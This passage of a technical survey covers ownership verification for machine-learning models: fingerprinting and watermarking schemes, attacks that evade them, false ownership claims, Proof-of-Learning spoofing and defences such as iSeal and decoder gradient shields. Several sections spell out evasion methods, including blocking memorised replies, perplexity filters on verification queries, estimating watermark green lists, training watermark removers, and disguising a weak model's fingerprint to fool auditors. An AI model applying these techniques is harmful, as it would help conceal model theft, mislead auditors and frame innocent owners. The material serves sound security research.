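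The owner's model gets nearly all of these images wrong. A copy tends to get them wrong too, so its distance from the owner's model is small, while an independent model gets most of them right. The second measure compares the full lists of confidence scores. The other four compare the outputs of individual neurons or whole layers, so the judge needs the suspect's weights.

For each measure, the owner trains independent models and sets a threshold somewhat below their typical distance. The owner judges a suspect to be a copy if it falls below the threshold on more than half of the available measures.

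On CIFAR-10, independent models had a robustness distance of about 0.92, and the threshold was 0.816. Retrained or pruned versions of the stolen file scored at most 0.32 on average, but a Knockoff surrogate scored 0.715, much closer to the threshold. DeepJudge missed surrogates from an older attack, but these were only 40% accurate, so missing them does the owner little harm.

Chen and colleagues then attacked their own system. The thief has the model file and knows the measures. In the first two rows, the thief also has the secret test inputs. The owner's model was 84.8% accurate.

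| What the thief does | Copy's accuracy | Votes from the two query measures | Votes from the four weight measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrains on the test images for the query measures | 81.4% | 0 of 2 | 4 of 4 |
| Retrains on the test inputs for the weight measures | 71.9% | 2 of 2 | 2 of 4 |
| Uses adversarial training | 74.5% | 0 of 2 | 4 of 4 |
| Adapts the model to read house numbers | 93.3% (new task) | Not applicable | 4 of 4 |

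DeepJudge identifies all four copies if the judge can inspect their weights. An owner who can only send queries would fail to identify the first and third. Surrogates made by extraction are likely to be harder to identify, because their neurons need not correspond to the original's. Chen and colleagues tested surrogates with only the two query-based measures.

The query measures worked again once the owner made fresh test images. Against adversarial training, the owner had to start from photographs that their own model was unsure about. But an owner facing an unknown thief can't tell which set of test images to use.

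Chen and colleagues ran similar attacks on three older methods: a trigger watermark, the weight watermark of Uchida and colleagues, and IPGuard, a fingerprint made from images close to the decision boundary. In the first attack, the thief knows the secret triggers, message or test images and retrains the model against them.

| Model tested | Trigger watermark: triggers matched | Weight watermark: bits wrong | IPGuard: images matched |
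|---|---|---|---|
| Owner's model | 100% | 3.1% | 100% |
| Copy retrained against the secret | 0.01% | 46.3% | 1.2% |
| Copy with adversarial training | 5.5% | 4.0% | 4.2% |
| Copy adapted to house numbers | Not applicable | 6.1% | Not applicable |
| Independent models | 0.03–0.05% | about 50% | 2.2–3.1% |

They conclude that these attacks completely break all three methods, but in their results the weight watermark survived both adversarial training and the change of task. It failed only against a thief who knew the secret message, and that attack lowered the accuracy of the thief's model by more than 12 points.

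### One attack on both fingerprints and watermarks

A thief usually doesn't know which defence an owner chose. *IPRemover* (Zong, Chow and colleagues, AAAI 2024) presents an attack for this situation, in which the thief has the model file but no data and knows nothing about the defence.

1. The thief trains many small image generators. Each learns to turn random noise into images that the stolen model confidently assigns to chosen classes, and that have the same internal statistics as its original training data.
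2. A new model trains from scratch on these images.
3. The new model then learns from the stolen one, but only partly. Its target is a mixture

$$\epsilon v+(1-\epsilon)q$$

where *v* is the stolen model's answer. In *q*, the new model's own top label gets a high score and all the other classes share the rest equally. A smaller ε makes the copy resemble the original less.

On CIFAR-10, the copy matched none of IPGuard's images and 5.2% of an entangled watermark's triggers, below the 10% threshold for identifying a copy. It scored 44% on MetaFinger, a fingerprint made of noisy images that only the owner's model classifies correctly, which has a threshold of 62%. Evading these three tests lowered the copy's accuracy by about 8 to 10 points. A thief with 5% of the labelled training data evaded MetaFinger more easily and lost only 3.5 points.

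Zong and colleagues based their fingerprint thresholds for IPGuard and DeepJudge on the more copy-like of only two independent models, so the exact margins are uncertain. On traffic signs, the copy scored above IPGuard's threshold (0.06 against 0.03), but they argue that a threshold that low would be unreliable.

Their DeepJudge results also show a risk of false accusations. The copy's robustness distance was 0.426, well below DeepJudge's original threshold of 0.816, so it would have been flagged. But an independent model scored 0.326, which made it look even more like a copy. With some settings for the adversarial examples, independent models scored below 0.1. Zong and colleagues suspect that their use of standard normalisation, a routine rescaling of the input images, caused this. Using a threshold calibrated on one group's models could therefore lead to accusations against innocent developers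 who merely prepare their images differently.

### An owner who prepares false evidence

All of these errors happen with an honest owner. *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) considers a dishonest one, who wants to claim models that other people built. The accuser has data like the suspect's but no access to the suspect model, which may not exist yet.

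The attack on conferrable fingerprints is almost embarrassingly simple. An honest owner subtracts the error of independent models when searching for an image. The dishonest owner adds it instead:

$$L_{\text{owner}}(x',y)+L_{\text{independent}}(x',y)$$

The search now finds images that fool every model trained for the task. The accuser commits to these images and their labels, obtains a timestamp and waits for a competitor. The accuser can also present the same images as a watermark's trigger set. In dataset inference, the accuser alters the "private" images so that they lie far from any model's decision boundaries.

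The verdict depends on the judge's threshold. Liu and colleagues favor a "mixed threshold" as the most sensible, where the judge makes some copies and some independent models and averages their match rates. A stricter judge requires at least as many matches as the lowest-scoring copy. The table shows results for an innocent CIFAR-10 model that shared neither data nor architecture with the accuser's.

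| Method | Mixed threshold | Strict threshold | Innocent model's match rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract images (Adi and colleagues) | 29.0% | 48.0% | 94.3% |
| Entangled watermark | 32.9% | 64.0% | 69.3% |
| Blind watermark | 61.5% | 100% | 94.3% |
| DAWN | 38.5% | 76.0% | 69.3% |
| Conferrable examples | 57.5% | 87.0% | 94.3% |

The false claim succeeds every time at the mixed threshold. The blind watermark and DAWN resist it at the strict threshold, but that threshold requires a perfect score for the blind watermark, so a real thief could escape by spoiling a single trigger.

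The attack also worked on Amazon's Rekognition, a commercial service that recognises facial features. Liu and colleagues knew neither its architecture nor its training data, yet Rekognition matched about 68% of their images, enough to pass even the strict thresholds for all five methods. The accuser can reuse the evidence against every competitor, and for CIFAR-10 it took about 14 minutes to compute, plus roughly three hours to train ten independent models.

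The binomial calculation for trigger sets does not protect against false accusations here. It is valid only if the secret labels are independent of how innocent models behave, and this accuser has chosen images to which nearly every model gives those labels.

*FIT-Print* (2025) found the same weakness in three newer methods that compare models' outputs. After the attack, independent models were about as close to the accuser's model as real copies were, or closer. The paper proposes "targeted" fingerprints as a remedy.

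### What a judge can take out of the accuser's hands

A dated commitment stops an accuser from building evidence around a competitor's finished model. Liu and colleagues assume that the judge already requires such a commitment, but their attack still works because the accuser can build evidence that fits every model without knowing any particular one.

The judge could ask for proof that the accuser followed the published recipe. A cryptographic proof can show that a computation ran correctly, but the accuser might choose poisoned trigger images before it begins. For a fingerprint, the proof would have to cover the whole training of the accuser's model, which Liu and colleagues think would take far too much computation.

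A more practical check is for the judge to train several independent models and test the evidence on them. If those models are also identified as copies, the judge rejects the claim. But an accuser who files enough claims could extract the judge's models from the verdicts, just as an attacker extracts an owner's model from its answers. The accuser could then tailor evidence that clears the judge's models but still identifies everyone else's as copies. Liu and colleagues therefore want judges to limit or charge for disputes.

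Judges can also choose the test inputs. For fingerprints, the judge can wait until a dispute begins and then compute the test images from the accuser's model. A watermark's triggers have to exist before training, so every owner would need the judge's help before releasing a model, even if no dispute follows. Neither DAWN nor dataset inference can use this safeguard, because DAWN's triggers come from customers' queries and a dishonest owner can tamper with a training set in advance. *iSeal* (2025) applies the idea to language models by having the judge assign both the verification queries and the expected responses.

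Innocent developers can partly protect themselves with adversarial training. In one CIFAR-10 test, it cut the match rate of the false evidence from 94.3% to 32.5% and lowered accuracy by about 3 points. The reduced match rate is still above the mixed threshold for the abstract images. Thieves also use adversarial training to escape fingerprints, so a judge can't treat it as a sign of guilt or innocence.

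Newer methods use more elaborate decision rules. *IrisFP* (2026) groups its adversarial examples into fingerprints, gives each fingerprint its own threshold and takes a vote. *LiteGuard* (2026) pairs each fingerprint with a small trained verifier and averages the verifiers' confidence. For language models, *The Shape of Ownership* (2026) requires 22 matching responses out of 100, a threshold derived from a bound on accidental matches. These rules can reduce accidental errors, but they don't by themselves show whether the accuser chose the evidence honestly. With LiteGuard, a judge would have to check the verifiers as well as the inputs.

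### A training history as evidence

A judge could also ask each side to show how it built its model. In *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), the owner saves the model's weights at intervals during training, together with the data and settings used in between. A verifier picks some intervals, repeats the training from the saved weights at the start of each, and checks that the result is close to the next saved weights. Hardware differences prevent an exact match, so the verifier allows a tolerance.

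A thief with a stolen model file has no training log and must invent one. *Proof-of-Learning* counts this as dishonest spoofing if it takes less computation than the original training. The thief might reconstruct the owner's log, produce a different valid log, pass off an invalid one, or make a valid log for a slightly altered model. The paper argues from experiments that spoofing would take as much computation as honest training.

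Within months, *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2021) described a way to forge the proof with much less computation. The thief invents a series of saved points ending at the stolen model, then alters the training data slightly, as one would alter an image to fool a classifier, until repeating each step gives a result within the tolerance.

*Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) argues that the problem is worse than this attack showed. Its spoofs work across different verifier settings and take a fraction of the computation that earlier ones needed. It also shows that the assumptions needed for a secure verifier depend on open problems in learning theory, and concludes that nobody can build a provably robust version without a better understanding of how deep networks train.

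A dated commitment to the training log would help against a thief who steals the file later, though committing to the finished model would give the owner much the same protection. Neither commitment helps much against extraction, because a thief who trained a surrogate on the service's answers can give the judge a genuine log of every training step.

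## Do fingerprints of language models hold against an attacker who expects them?

With language models, an owner often has to trace a copied file instead of a surrogate. In 2024, an anonymous user posted a model called miqu-1-70b on the sharing site Hugging Face. It turned out to be an internal model that a company had shared privately under early access. The same year, a team released Llama3-V without crediting the open model behind it, and withdrew it after public scrutiny that included fingerprint queries. In *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025) cite both cases and ask whether fingerprint tests would still work if the person running the copy expected them.

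The host of a language model has its weights and can screen every query, like a thief with a stolen image classifier. The host can also retrain the model or change how it picks words, while the model's owner can only send queries and read the replies.

### Optimised, planted and statistical fingerprints

A language model writes one token at a time, after giving every possible next token a probability. The owner makes an optimised fingerprint without changing the model, by searching for a prompt that only this model answers in a particular way. The usual search method, greedy coordinate gradient, keeps swapping tokens in the prompt for others that make the desired reply more likely. ProFLingo, for example, finds a string of up to 32 tokens that makes the model give a wrong answer to a common-sense question, such as that the sun rises in the north.

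A planted fingerprint is the text version of a trigger set. The owner fine-tunes the model (trains it a little further) on secret pairs of prompts and replies. Instructional Fingerprints uses prompts that openly mention a fingerprint and ask the model to decrypt a message. Chain & Hash pairs unusual but readable questions with randomly chosen words, and binds the pairs together cryptographically to prevent false ownership claims (Russinovich, Cai and Salem, 2026, *Hey, That's My Model! Introducing Chain & Hash, an LLM Fingerprinting Technique*).

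Statistical fingerprints have no fixed reply. In *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* (2025), the owner picks a subject or language, such as medicine or French, and trains the model to favour certain words there. A secret key and the preceding token sort the vocabulary into a "green" list, typically a quarter of all tokens, and a "red" list. The judge sends many queries on the chosen subject, counts the green tokens *N<sub>G</sub>* among *L* tokens of replies, and computes

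$$z=\frac{N_G-\gamma L}{\sqrt{\gamma(1-\gamma)L}}$$

where γ is the green share of the vocabulary. With γ = 0.25, an innocent model should produce about 250 green tokens in 1,000. A count of 305 gives *z* = 4, which happens by chance about 3 times in 100,000.

### Checking for an exact reply

Nasery and colleagues assume that the host knows the fingerprinting method but not the owner's secret prompts or key. They also assume that the host has no other model of equal quality, since otherwise it would have little reason to steal this one. They measure an attack's success by the share of verification queries that fail, and its damage to the model by the relative loss of accuracy on four standard tests of instruction following, mathematics, science and factual recall.

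Six schemes in the study plant fingerprints that depend on the model repeating a memorised reply. The host can prevent this by blocking the model's most likely words at the start of every reply, without having to recognise the prompt.

Suppose the owner has planted the question "Who keeps the lighthouse at Port Ellery?" with the secret reply "Pelican". For the first token of its reply, the stolen model gives "Pelican" a probability of 0.96, the fragment "Pel" 0.02 and "The" 0.01.

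| What the host blocks | Reply | Secret at the start? | Secret anywhere? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Pelican | Yes | Yes |
| The likeliest first token | Pelican, spelled as "Pel" and "ican" | Yes | Yes |
| The two likeliest first tokens | The keeper is a pelican | No | Yes |
| "Pelican" and its fragments, for 16 tokens | The keeper is a retired sailor | No | No |

An owner might instead train the model to reply "The keeper is a pelican" and look only for the last word. That word isn't among the likely first tokens, so the host has to look ahead by generating several continuations. It ignores common words and words from the question, and blocks any other word that keeps recurring.

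Blocking the most likely tokens defeated 80% of queries against Instructional Fingerprints when the judge checked the start of the reply, but only 38% when the judge looked for the keyword anywhere. Looking ahead raised the 38% to 87.5%.

### Replies that are too confident

Blocking words in every reply also gives customers worse answers. If somebody asks for the capital of France, the host's service will block the word "Paris". In the tests, answers to short factual questions degraded most.

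The model also assigns far higher probability to memorised replies than to most ordinary text, and the host can use this to limit the damage. In the example, the host might block a token only if its probability exceeds 0.9. A request for a nice name for a boat would then be unaffected, because no single answer is that probable. The filter might still block "Paris", so it can still harm some ordinary replies.

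Owners can't easily fix this by training the fingerprint less firmly. Nasery and colleagues point out that a less confident fingerprint is more likely to vanish when somebody fine-tunes the model on unrelated data.

The table gives their results for the planted schemes under the attack that worked best on each. The secret counts as a match wherever it appears in the reply.

| Scheme | What the owner plants | Queries defeated | Loss of usefulness |
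|---|---|---|---|
| Instructional Fingerprints | A "decryption" with a fixed wording | 100% | Under 5% |
| Chain & Hash | A random word | 95% | Under 6% |
| Perinucleus | A plausible but unlikely word | 100% | Under 5% |
| Implicit Fingerprints | A natural-looking sentence | 100% | About 5% |
| FPEdit | A short phrase, edited into the weights | About 90% | About 10% |
| EditMF | An invented fact about a novel | 70% to 95% | Almost none |

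The host had to sacrifice more to attack FPEdit because editing the weights directly leaves the model less overconfident. With EditMF, the judge asked the question in four wordings and needed only one correct answer. The attack defeated about 95% of these tests on a Qwen model and 70% on a Llama model.

An attack that defeats 95% of fingerprints can still leave the host exposed, because an owner can try them all. The Chain & Hash test used 128 fingerprints, so about six would still work. How much six matches prove depends on how often unrelated models use the secret words. One published example has the secret word "Every", which could easily appear in an unrelated model's reply.

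*Inhibitory Attacks on Backdoor-based Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (Fu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) considers a host that has stolen three good models instead of one. Each has a different fingerprint, and the host knows nothing about the fingerprints. At every step, each model lists its 20 likeliest tokens, and the service generally keeps only tokens that at least two models list, which removes a secret word listed by only one. This defeated every query for Instructional Fingerprints, Chain & Hash and Implicit Fingerprints, and the combined service was at least as accurate as the best of the three models.

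In their other attack, each model writes a whole reply and votes for the most natural-looking reply from the others. It defeated 98% to 100% of queries for the first two schemes but only 78% for Implicit Fingerprints, whose replies look more ordinary. Hitaj and Mancini's majority vote on image classifiers worked similarly.

### Queries that nobody would type

Optimised prompts tend to look like gibberish. One from RoFL, a scheme that starts its search from random tokens, mixes fragments of Russian, French, Chinese and English. The host can measure this with a small public language model, by computing the log-perplexity of each incoming query:

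$$-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

Here *p* is the probability that the small model assigns to each token *x<sub>i</sub>* given the tokens before it. The formula's value is low for ordinary sentences and high for strings that no person would write. Nasery and colleagues used a public collection of real chatbot conversations to choose a cut-off, and the service refused anything that scored above it.

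A filter using a Llama model with one billion parameters defeated all the queries from ProFLingo, RoFL and MergePrint with almost no loss of usefulness. MergePrint both optimises its prompts and plants them in the model, so that they survive merging with another model. GPT-2, from 2019, was nearly as good a filter, though it caught only about 90% of the RoFL prompts for one Qwen model. As with the filters for abstract images, the host needs only a sample of normal traffic, not the owner's secret.

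A host can defeat some of these prompts without identifying them. When *KinGuard* (2026) randomly deleted 5% of the characters from each query, ProFLingo failed entirely because it relies on an exact sequence of tokens. KinGuard's own fingerprint, which it plants as a body of related knowledge, survived every time. In the same tests, fine-tuning erased Chain & Hash completely, whereas Fu and colleagues found that fine-tuning removed none of the fingerprints they tried. The two studies used different data and training settings, so an owner shouldn't rely on either result alone.

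### Word statistics that an attacker can learn

Statistical fingerprints don't rely on fixed replies and can use natural questions, but the marked replies all favour tokens from the same green lists. Training also spreads this preference beyond the chosen subject. When Nasery and colleagues prompted a medical-domain model with ordinary English words, about 35% of the texts passed the watermark test at the 1% level, compared with about 1% expected from an unmarked model.

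A host can use this leak to estimate the lists.

1. The host takes a public model that uses the same tokens but has no fingerprint.
2. For a common word *t*<sub>1</sub> and a possible next word *t*<sub>2</sub>, the host compares the two models' probabilities across many texts *S*:

$$s=\log\frac{p_{\text{stolen}}(t_2\mid S,t_1)}{p_{\text{public}}(t_2\mid S,t_1)}$$

3. If *s* is unusually high and consistent, *t*<sub>2</sub> is probably on the green list for *t*<sub>1</sub>.
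4. When serving customers, the host lowers the scores of these suspected green words.

The attack covered the 6,000 most common English words. It made 65% of medical queries fail the test at the 1% level and reduced usefulness by 8%. The typical *p*-value rose from about 10<sup>−11</sup> to 0.05.

The remaining 35% of replies still pass, which is strong evidence against the host. If an innocent model passes each test independently with probability 0.01, it will pass ten or more of 100 tests only about 8 times in 100 million. The replies aren't quite independent, because they reuse common word pairs, so *Language Model Fingerprinting Requires Rethinking Watermark Teachers* (Hwang, Nasery and colleagues, 2026) counts each repeated sequence only once. The attack weakens this fingerprint but doesn't remove it. However, a host who sees many medical questions from one client may guess the subject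 and start refusing them.

The owner's customers get worse output in exchange for this resilience. The original scheme adds 4 to the score of every green token, which would raise the green share from 25% to about 95% if the model had no preference between tokens. Hwang and colleagues reproduced the French version and found that accuracy on a French benchmark fell only from 0.64 to 0.61. Quality fell much more in story writing. Perplexity, which here measures how improbable the text is under another model, rose from 4.63 to 28.27, and an AI judge's rating fell from 7.76 to 3.73 out of 10.

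They argue that a fingerprint can be much fainter than a watermark that must be detected in a single text, because a judge can pool replies. If 27% of tokens are green instead of 25%, 7,500 tokens, or about 38 replies of 200 tokens each, are enough to reach *z* = 4. Their version favours a green token only when the model already rates it nearly as highly as its first choice. In two of the better settings, perplexity rose by 2% and 4%. They checked that the signal survives compression, pruning, fine-tuning and changes of prompt, but their measure of robustness doesn't include a host who tries to learn the green lists.

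### iSeal's secret outside the model

*iSeal* is a planted fingerprint designed for cases where the host controls the whole service and may have seen an earlier test. It keeps part of the secret in a small separate network, the encoder, which the host never receives.

1. A registration authority draws a random key of 32 hexadecimal digits, one of about 3.4 × 10<sup>38</sup>. The key determines the encoder's weights, which then stay fixed.
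2. The authority assigns the owner a set of texts, such as short news items. The encoder turns each one into a hexadecimal string.
3. The owner fine-tunes the language model to turn these strings back into the texts. The target replies also contain redundant symbols from a Reed–Solomon code, which lets a decoder repair damaged messages.
4. In a dispute, the judge encodes one of the texts, sends the string to the suspect model, repairs the reply and measures how closely it matches the original. A score above a threshold means that the model is a copy.
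5. The judge uses a different text in the next dispute.

The iSeal paper reports 100% verification on 12 models against more than ten attacks, including fine-tuning, lower numerical precision, random sampling, deleted or added words, synonyms and paraphrasing. In another attack, a host learned one query and its reply during a lawsuit and passed them to an accomplice, who trained the model to forget them. Attacks of this kind reduced verification to 0% for earlier planted fingerprints. iSeal's verification rate was 99.8% in a repeat of the forgetting test. Strings made with a wrong key never triggered the fingerprint, even when the key was almost right.

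The mark lowered accuracy on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, from 64% to 55% for one model and by 1 to 3 points for three others.

The theoretical guarantee comes from the error-correcting code. If the code lengthens a message from *n* symbols to *N*, it can repair up to

$$t=\left\lfloor\frac{N-n}{2}\right\rfloor$$

wrong symbols. A 40-symbol message stretched to 60 would survive ten substitutions. Beyond that, the judge has to rely on the reply still resembling the original.

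The proof underestimates the damage from deleting or inserting a word because it counts each as a single error. Deleting the first symbol moves the other 59 out of place, and an ordinary Reed–Solomon decoder compares symbols position by position. iSeal survived word deletion in the experiments, but the proof's bound doesn't guarantee this.

### Which weaknesses the secret covers

iSeal's strongest answer is to the problem of exact replies, since the judge accepts a damaged one. Nothing protects it from a host who replaces the reply completely.

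The paper doesn't test whether the model is overconfident when it decodes a string. If it is, the host could block the model's most probable tokens throughout the reply. This may do more damage than editing a finished reply, because each forced change affects the words that follow. The three-model attack by Fu and colleagues is another obvious attack to try, since the other models wouldn't be able to decode the string.

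The verification queries are easy to recognise because few customers send long hexadecimal strings and expect a news item back. A host could refuse all such queries or pass them to another model, though this would inconvenience some programmers. The paper doesn't test such a filter, and its secret key doesn't protect against one. Fine-tuning on 10,000 random hexadecimal strings failed to erase the mark, but a host can block verification without erasing it.

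To keep an attacker from learning the pattern behind its fingerprints, iSeal relies on a proof that changing any part of the text or key changes at least about half of the encoded string, so one exposed pair helps little in predicting others. But the proof treats the encoder as linear, and the main experiments use a two-layer linear network. An attacker with enough exact pairs could solve for such an encoder, much as Tramèr and colleagues solved for the weights of a logistic regression. The judge would therefore have to limit how many pairs become public. The stolen model must also contain the ability to decode, which a host with the model file can study.

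iSeal assumes that the judge and the registration authority, who both handle the secret encoder, can be trusted. Nobody appears to have published an attack on it, but a simple filter is enough to catch its hexadecimal queries, and a test uses one query by default.

### Newer schemes and fresh queries

Several schemes from 2026 try to make the queries less conspicuous. *ForgetMark* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to forget selected facts, then asks about them in readable questions and looks for signs of the missing knowledge. *Construction-Driven Injection* (2026) mixes languages within a prompt and considers a host who filters odd inputs. But its judge still checks whether the reply begins with a fixed text, and the simplest blocking attack defeats that check.

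Other schemes try to limit the damage when queries leak. In *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* (2026), an attacker who had half of the fingerprint examples could train the model until none of the leaked ones worked. Spreading each fingerprint over more prompts preserved more evidence in those that had not leaked.

*AttnDiff* (2026) compares how two models distribute their attention over a text, on a similarity scale where 1 means identical. An attacker who knew 12 of the 60 pairs of test inputs and trained against them lowered the similarity on those 12 from 0.992 to 0.738, but the similarity on fresh inputs was still 0.991. The attack may have been weak, because with 24 known pairs it lowered the similarity on them only to 0.964. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) reports that its fingerprint also survives an attacker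 who knows the full method but not the owner's 200 private test inputs. Both methods examine a model's internal computation, so they are of little use against a host who offers only an API.

Fresh, private queries have a drawback in a public dispute. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) argues that outsiders can repeat a test only if its queries are public, but publishing them lets the provider prepare. Any query-based test fails if the provider has already tuned the model to pass it.

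An owner may be able to fingerprint a model with ordinary questions. In *From Textual Outputs to Probabilistic Signatures*, Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026) send a suspect model about 20 questions on subjects such as mathematics and programming. They then calculate the probability that the owner's model and three unrelated models assign to each token of the replies. If the replies fit the owner's model distinctly better than the others, the suspect is probably derived from it. The method does not rely on exact replies or strange prompts, and it plants no signal that an attacker could learn.

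The method is much less certain than a planted secret. At a 3% rate of false accusations, it detected 89% to 93% of the copies of three reasoning models, but only 54% of the copies of Llama-3.1-8B. A judge could hardly accept that many false accusations, and Yang and colleagues recommend the result only as supporting evidence. They leave adaptive attacks to future work.

An attacker could change the model's style. *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"* (2026) trains a weak model to imitate a stronger one's fingerprint, so that a dishonest service can sell it as the stronger one. The attacker knows what kind of questions the auditor asks and builds their own version of the auditor's test to select the most convincing replies. A thief might use the same training to make a stolen model look like somebody else's.

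## How much must an attacker know to remove a mark from a model's outputs?

An output watermark marks each text or image a model produces, so an attacker can try to remove it by altering the text or image rather than the model. A student may want to hide that a chatbot wrote an essay, and a model thief may want unmarked images to train a surrogate. Some attackers instead try to forge the mark so that people blame the model's owner for something the model never produced.

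### Green words and hidden bits

The statistical fingerprints in the previous section use green lists from a text watermark published in 2023. These lists depend on a secret key and the preceding token. *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models* (Jovanović, Staab and Vechev, 2024) describes the original scheme, in which the model favours green tokens in everything it writes and the detector tests one text at a time.

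Take a text of 200 words, treat each word as one token, and suppose that a quarter of the vocabulary is green each time. An innocent text will contain about 50 green words, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 6.1. If the text contains 90, the z-score is

$$z=\frac{90-50}{6.1}\approx 6.5$$

and an innocent text would reach that less than once in a billion times. A detector that demands *z* = 4 needs at least 75 green words.

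To escape detection, the attacker must remove 16 green words. Replacing a word blindly gives the new word a random colour and redraws the lists for the next word. Each blind edit therefore removes 0.4 green words on average, so the attacker must replace about 40 words, a fifth of the text, for an even chance of passing. An attacker who knew the lists could swap green words for red ones and would need only about 13 edits.

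Image watermarks usually rely on a trained network, the decoder, to read the mark. *Wide Flat Minimum Watermarking for Robust Ownership Verification of GANs* (Fei, Xia and colleagues, 2023) trains an image generator so that a fixed decoder reads the same bit string from every picture the generator makes. With a 100-bit string, an unrelated picture matches each bit half the time and matches 74 or more bits about 8 times in 10 million. An attack that lowers the decoder's accuracy to 70% per bit leaves about 22% of marked pictures reaching that threshold. This scheme has no word list to steal, but an attacker can learn a great deal from the decoder's responses.

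### Training a remover against the decoder

*Decoder Gradient Shield* (An, Hua and colleagues, 2025) studied services that remove rain from photographs or change their style. An encoder hides a small picture, such as a logo, in every result. A decoder recovers the hidden picture from a marked image and returns a blank white picture for any other. The owner lets anyone query the decoder, so that people can check where an image came from.

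The attacker knows how such systems work but has neither network's weights. The attack trains a third network, the remover.

1. The attacker collects marked images from the service. The experiments used 6,000.
2. The remover alters each image a little.
3. The attacker sends the altered image to the decoder and gets a picture back.
4. The attacker adjusts the remover to make that picture whiter while keeping the altered image close to the original.

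With *Y* for the marked image, *R* for the remover, *D* for the decoder and *W*<sub>0</sub> for the white picture, the remover minimises

$$\lVert D(R(Y))-W_0\rVert^2+\lVert R(Y)-Y\rVert^2$$

Step 4 requires the decoder's gradient, which describes how its output changes with small changes to the image. An attacker can estimate the gradient by sending slightly different versions of the image and comparing the outputs. An and colleagues instead gave their attacker the exact gradient. The first term then fell to about 10<sup>−8</sup> for rain removal and 10<sup>−14</sup> for style transfer, and the decoder returned nearly blank pictures.

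### A shield that reverses the gradient

An owner who wants to keep the decoder public can't refuse the attacker's queries, because they look like those of an honest person checking a marked image. The shield instead alters the reply whenever the decoder finds something very close to the logo (a correlation above 0.96). If *W* is the true logo and *Z* the decoder's raw output, the shield returns

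$$Z^*=W-P\,(Z-W)$$

where *P* is a secret matrix. In the experiments it had positive numbers on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so each pixel had its own multiplier.

Suppose one pixel of the logo has brightness 0.2, where 1 is white, and the remover has made slight progress by raising it to 0.25. With a multiplier of 0.5, the shield returns 0.2 − 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.175. The pixel appears darker, so the attacker's training pushes the remover away from the change that was working. An honest user still sees the logo, with a difference too small to notice.

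With the shield in place, the attacker's error barely changed, and the decoder could still read the logo after the attack. The calculation took less than 0.2 milliseconds per image.

To undo the shield exactly, the attacker would compute

$$Z=W+P^{-1}(W-Z^*)$$

Removing the mark requires *W* and *P*. The decoder returns a good approximation of *W* for any marked image, but the owner never reveals *P*. An and colleagues tested an attacker who guessed that every multiplier was 1, but this didn't work well enough to remove the logo.

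The attacker may not need *P*, however. If the error does not fall, an obvious response is to reverse the direction of every update. Because the multipliers are all positive, this moves each pixel of the decoder's output in the right direction again, though at the wrong speed. An and colleagues accept that a reversed gradient lets the remover learn, and they counter it by making the multipliers tiny. The shield withstood the reversal when the multipliers were below about one in a million, because the remover then learned too slowly to matter.

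This protection looks fragile, since an attacker who suspects it could multiply the first term of the objective by a million. An and colleagues don't test a reversal combined with such rescaling. The attacker would also need to evade the shield only until the correlation drops below 0.96, after which the decoder returns its true output.

On a real service, rounding would probably help the owner more than the reversal does. An ordinary image file has 256 brightness levels, so rounding erases a change of a ten-millionth and the attacker receives the same logo every time. The decoder then acts only as a yes-or-no detector for marked images, which is a sensible defence but a simpler one than the formula suggests.

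*Decoder Gradient Shields* (An, Hua and colleagues, 2026), a longer version of the work, draws new multipliers for every query. It also adds two variants that disturb the decoder's input or one of its inner layers, in random directions chosen so that the reply barely changes. All three defences kept the logo readable in every test. Random positive multipliers have a positive average, so drawing new ones for each query would slow an attacker who reverses the gradient but might not stop them.

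The same group also found a way around the decoder altogether. An, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Box-Free Watermarks for Image-to-Image Models via Query-Based Reverse Engineering*, note that a rain-removal service has nothing to remove from a photograph taken on a dry day. It returns the same photograph with the mark added. An attacker who sends thousands of dry photographs gets before-and-after pairs, and can train a network *S* to add the mark the way the service does. For a rainy photograph *a* with the marked result *b*′, the clean result is then roughly

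$$\hat b=b'-\bigl(S(a)-a\bigr)$$

The part in brackets is the mark the service would have added to the rainy photograph, which is close to the mark it added to the result. The attack removed the mark from every test image, with good picture quality. The attacker knew what the service was for, but had no access to the decoder and didn't know the logo. An and colleagues suggest defending against this by checking whether the model changed the input, and returning the original unmarked if it didn't. The shield doesn't protect against this attack, and *Decoder Gradient Shields* places attacks that bypass the decoder outside its scope.

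### Noisy scores and half a key

A text detector that reports its z-score leaks information in a similar way. In the 200-word example, turning one green word red lowers *z* by 1/6.1, or about 0.16. The attacker can change a word, resubmit the text and see whether the score rose or fell. Milis and colleagues found that reporting a *p*-value for the whole text is about as revealing as reporting a score for every token, for the same reason.

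In 2024, Pang and colleagues proposed adding random noise to the score before reporting it. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 would hide a difference of 0.16, and an attacker would have to average about 300 replies for each version of the text to measure that difference with any confidence. The owner can block averaging by always adding the same noise to the score for the same text, as Xu and colleagues suggested for graph networks.

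Noise of this size gives honest users more wrong verdicts, mostly on short texts. If the threshold stays at 4, the false-positive rate rises from about 3 in 100,000 to 2.3 in 1,000. Keeping the old rate requires a threshold of about 5.7. For a model that picks green words 45% of the time, the detector would then miss about 28% of marked 200-word texts, up from about 1%. With 800 words, the average score would be 13, and the noise would hardly matter.

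Milis and colleagues propose publishing half of the watermark. For each token, the model chooses at random between a public and a private key. Anyone can test a text with the public key, while the provider tests it with both. An attacker who uses the public detector to guide their edits changes the public signal more than the private one. To check for this, the provider subtracts the private score from the public score for each token and adds up the differences. It then flips their signs at random many times to see how often chance alone would produce so large an imbalance.

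The study compared three kinds of public detector, first without the split key. A detector that reveals every token's score let attackers forge the mark on up to 79% of human-written answers. With a detector that gives only a yes-or-no result, forgery succeeded about 1% of the time or less. The yes-or-no detector did help attackers somewhat with removing the mark, because they could use it to check when to stop editing.

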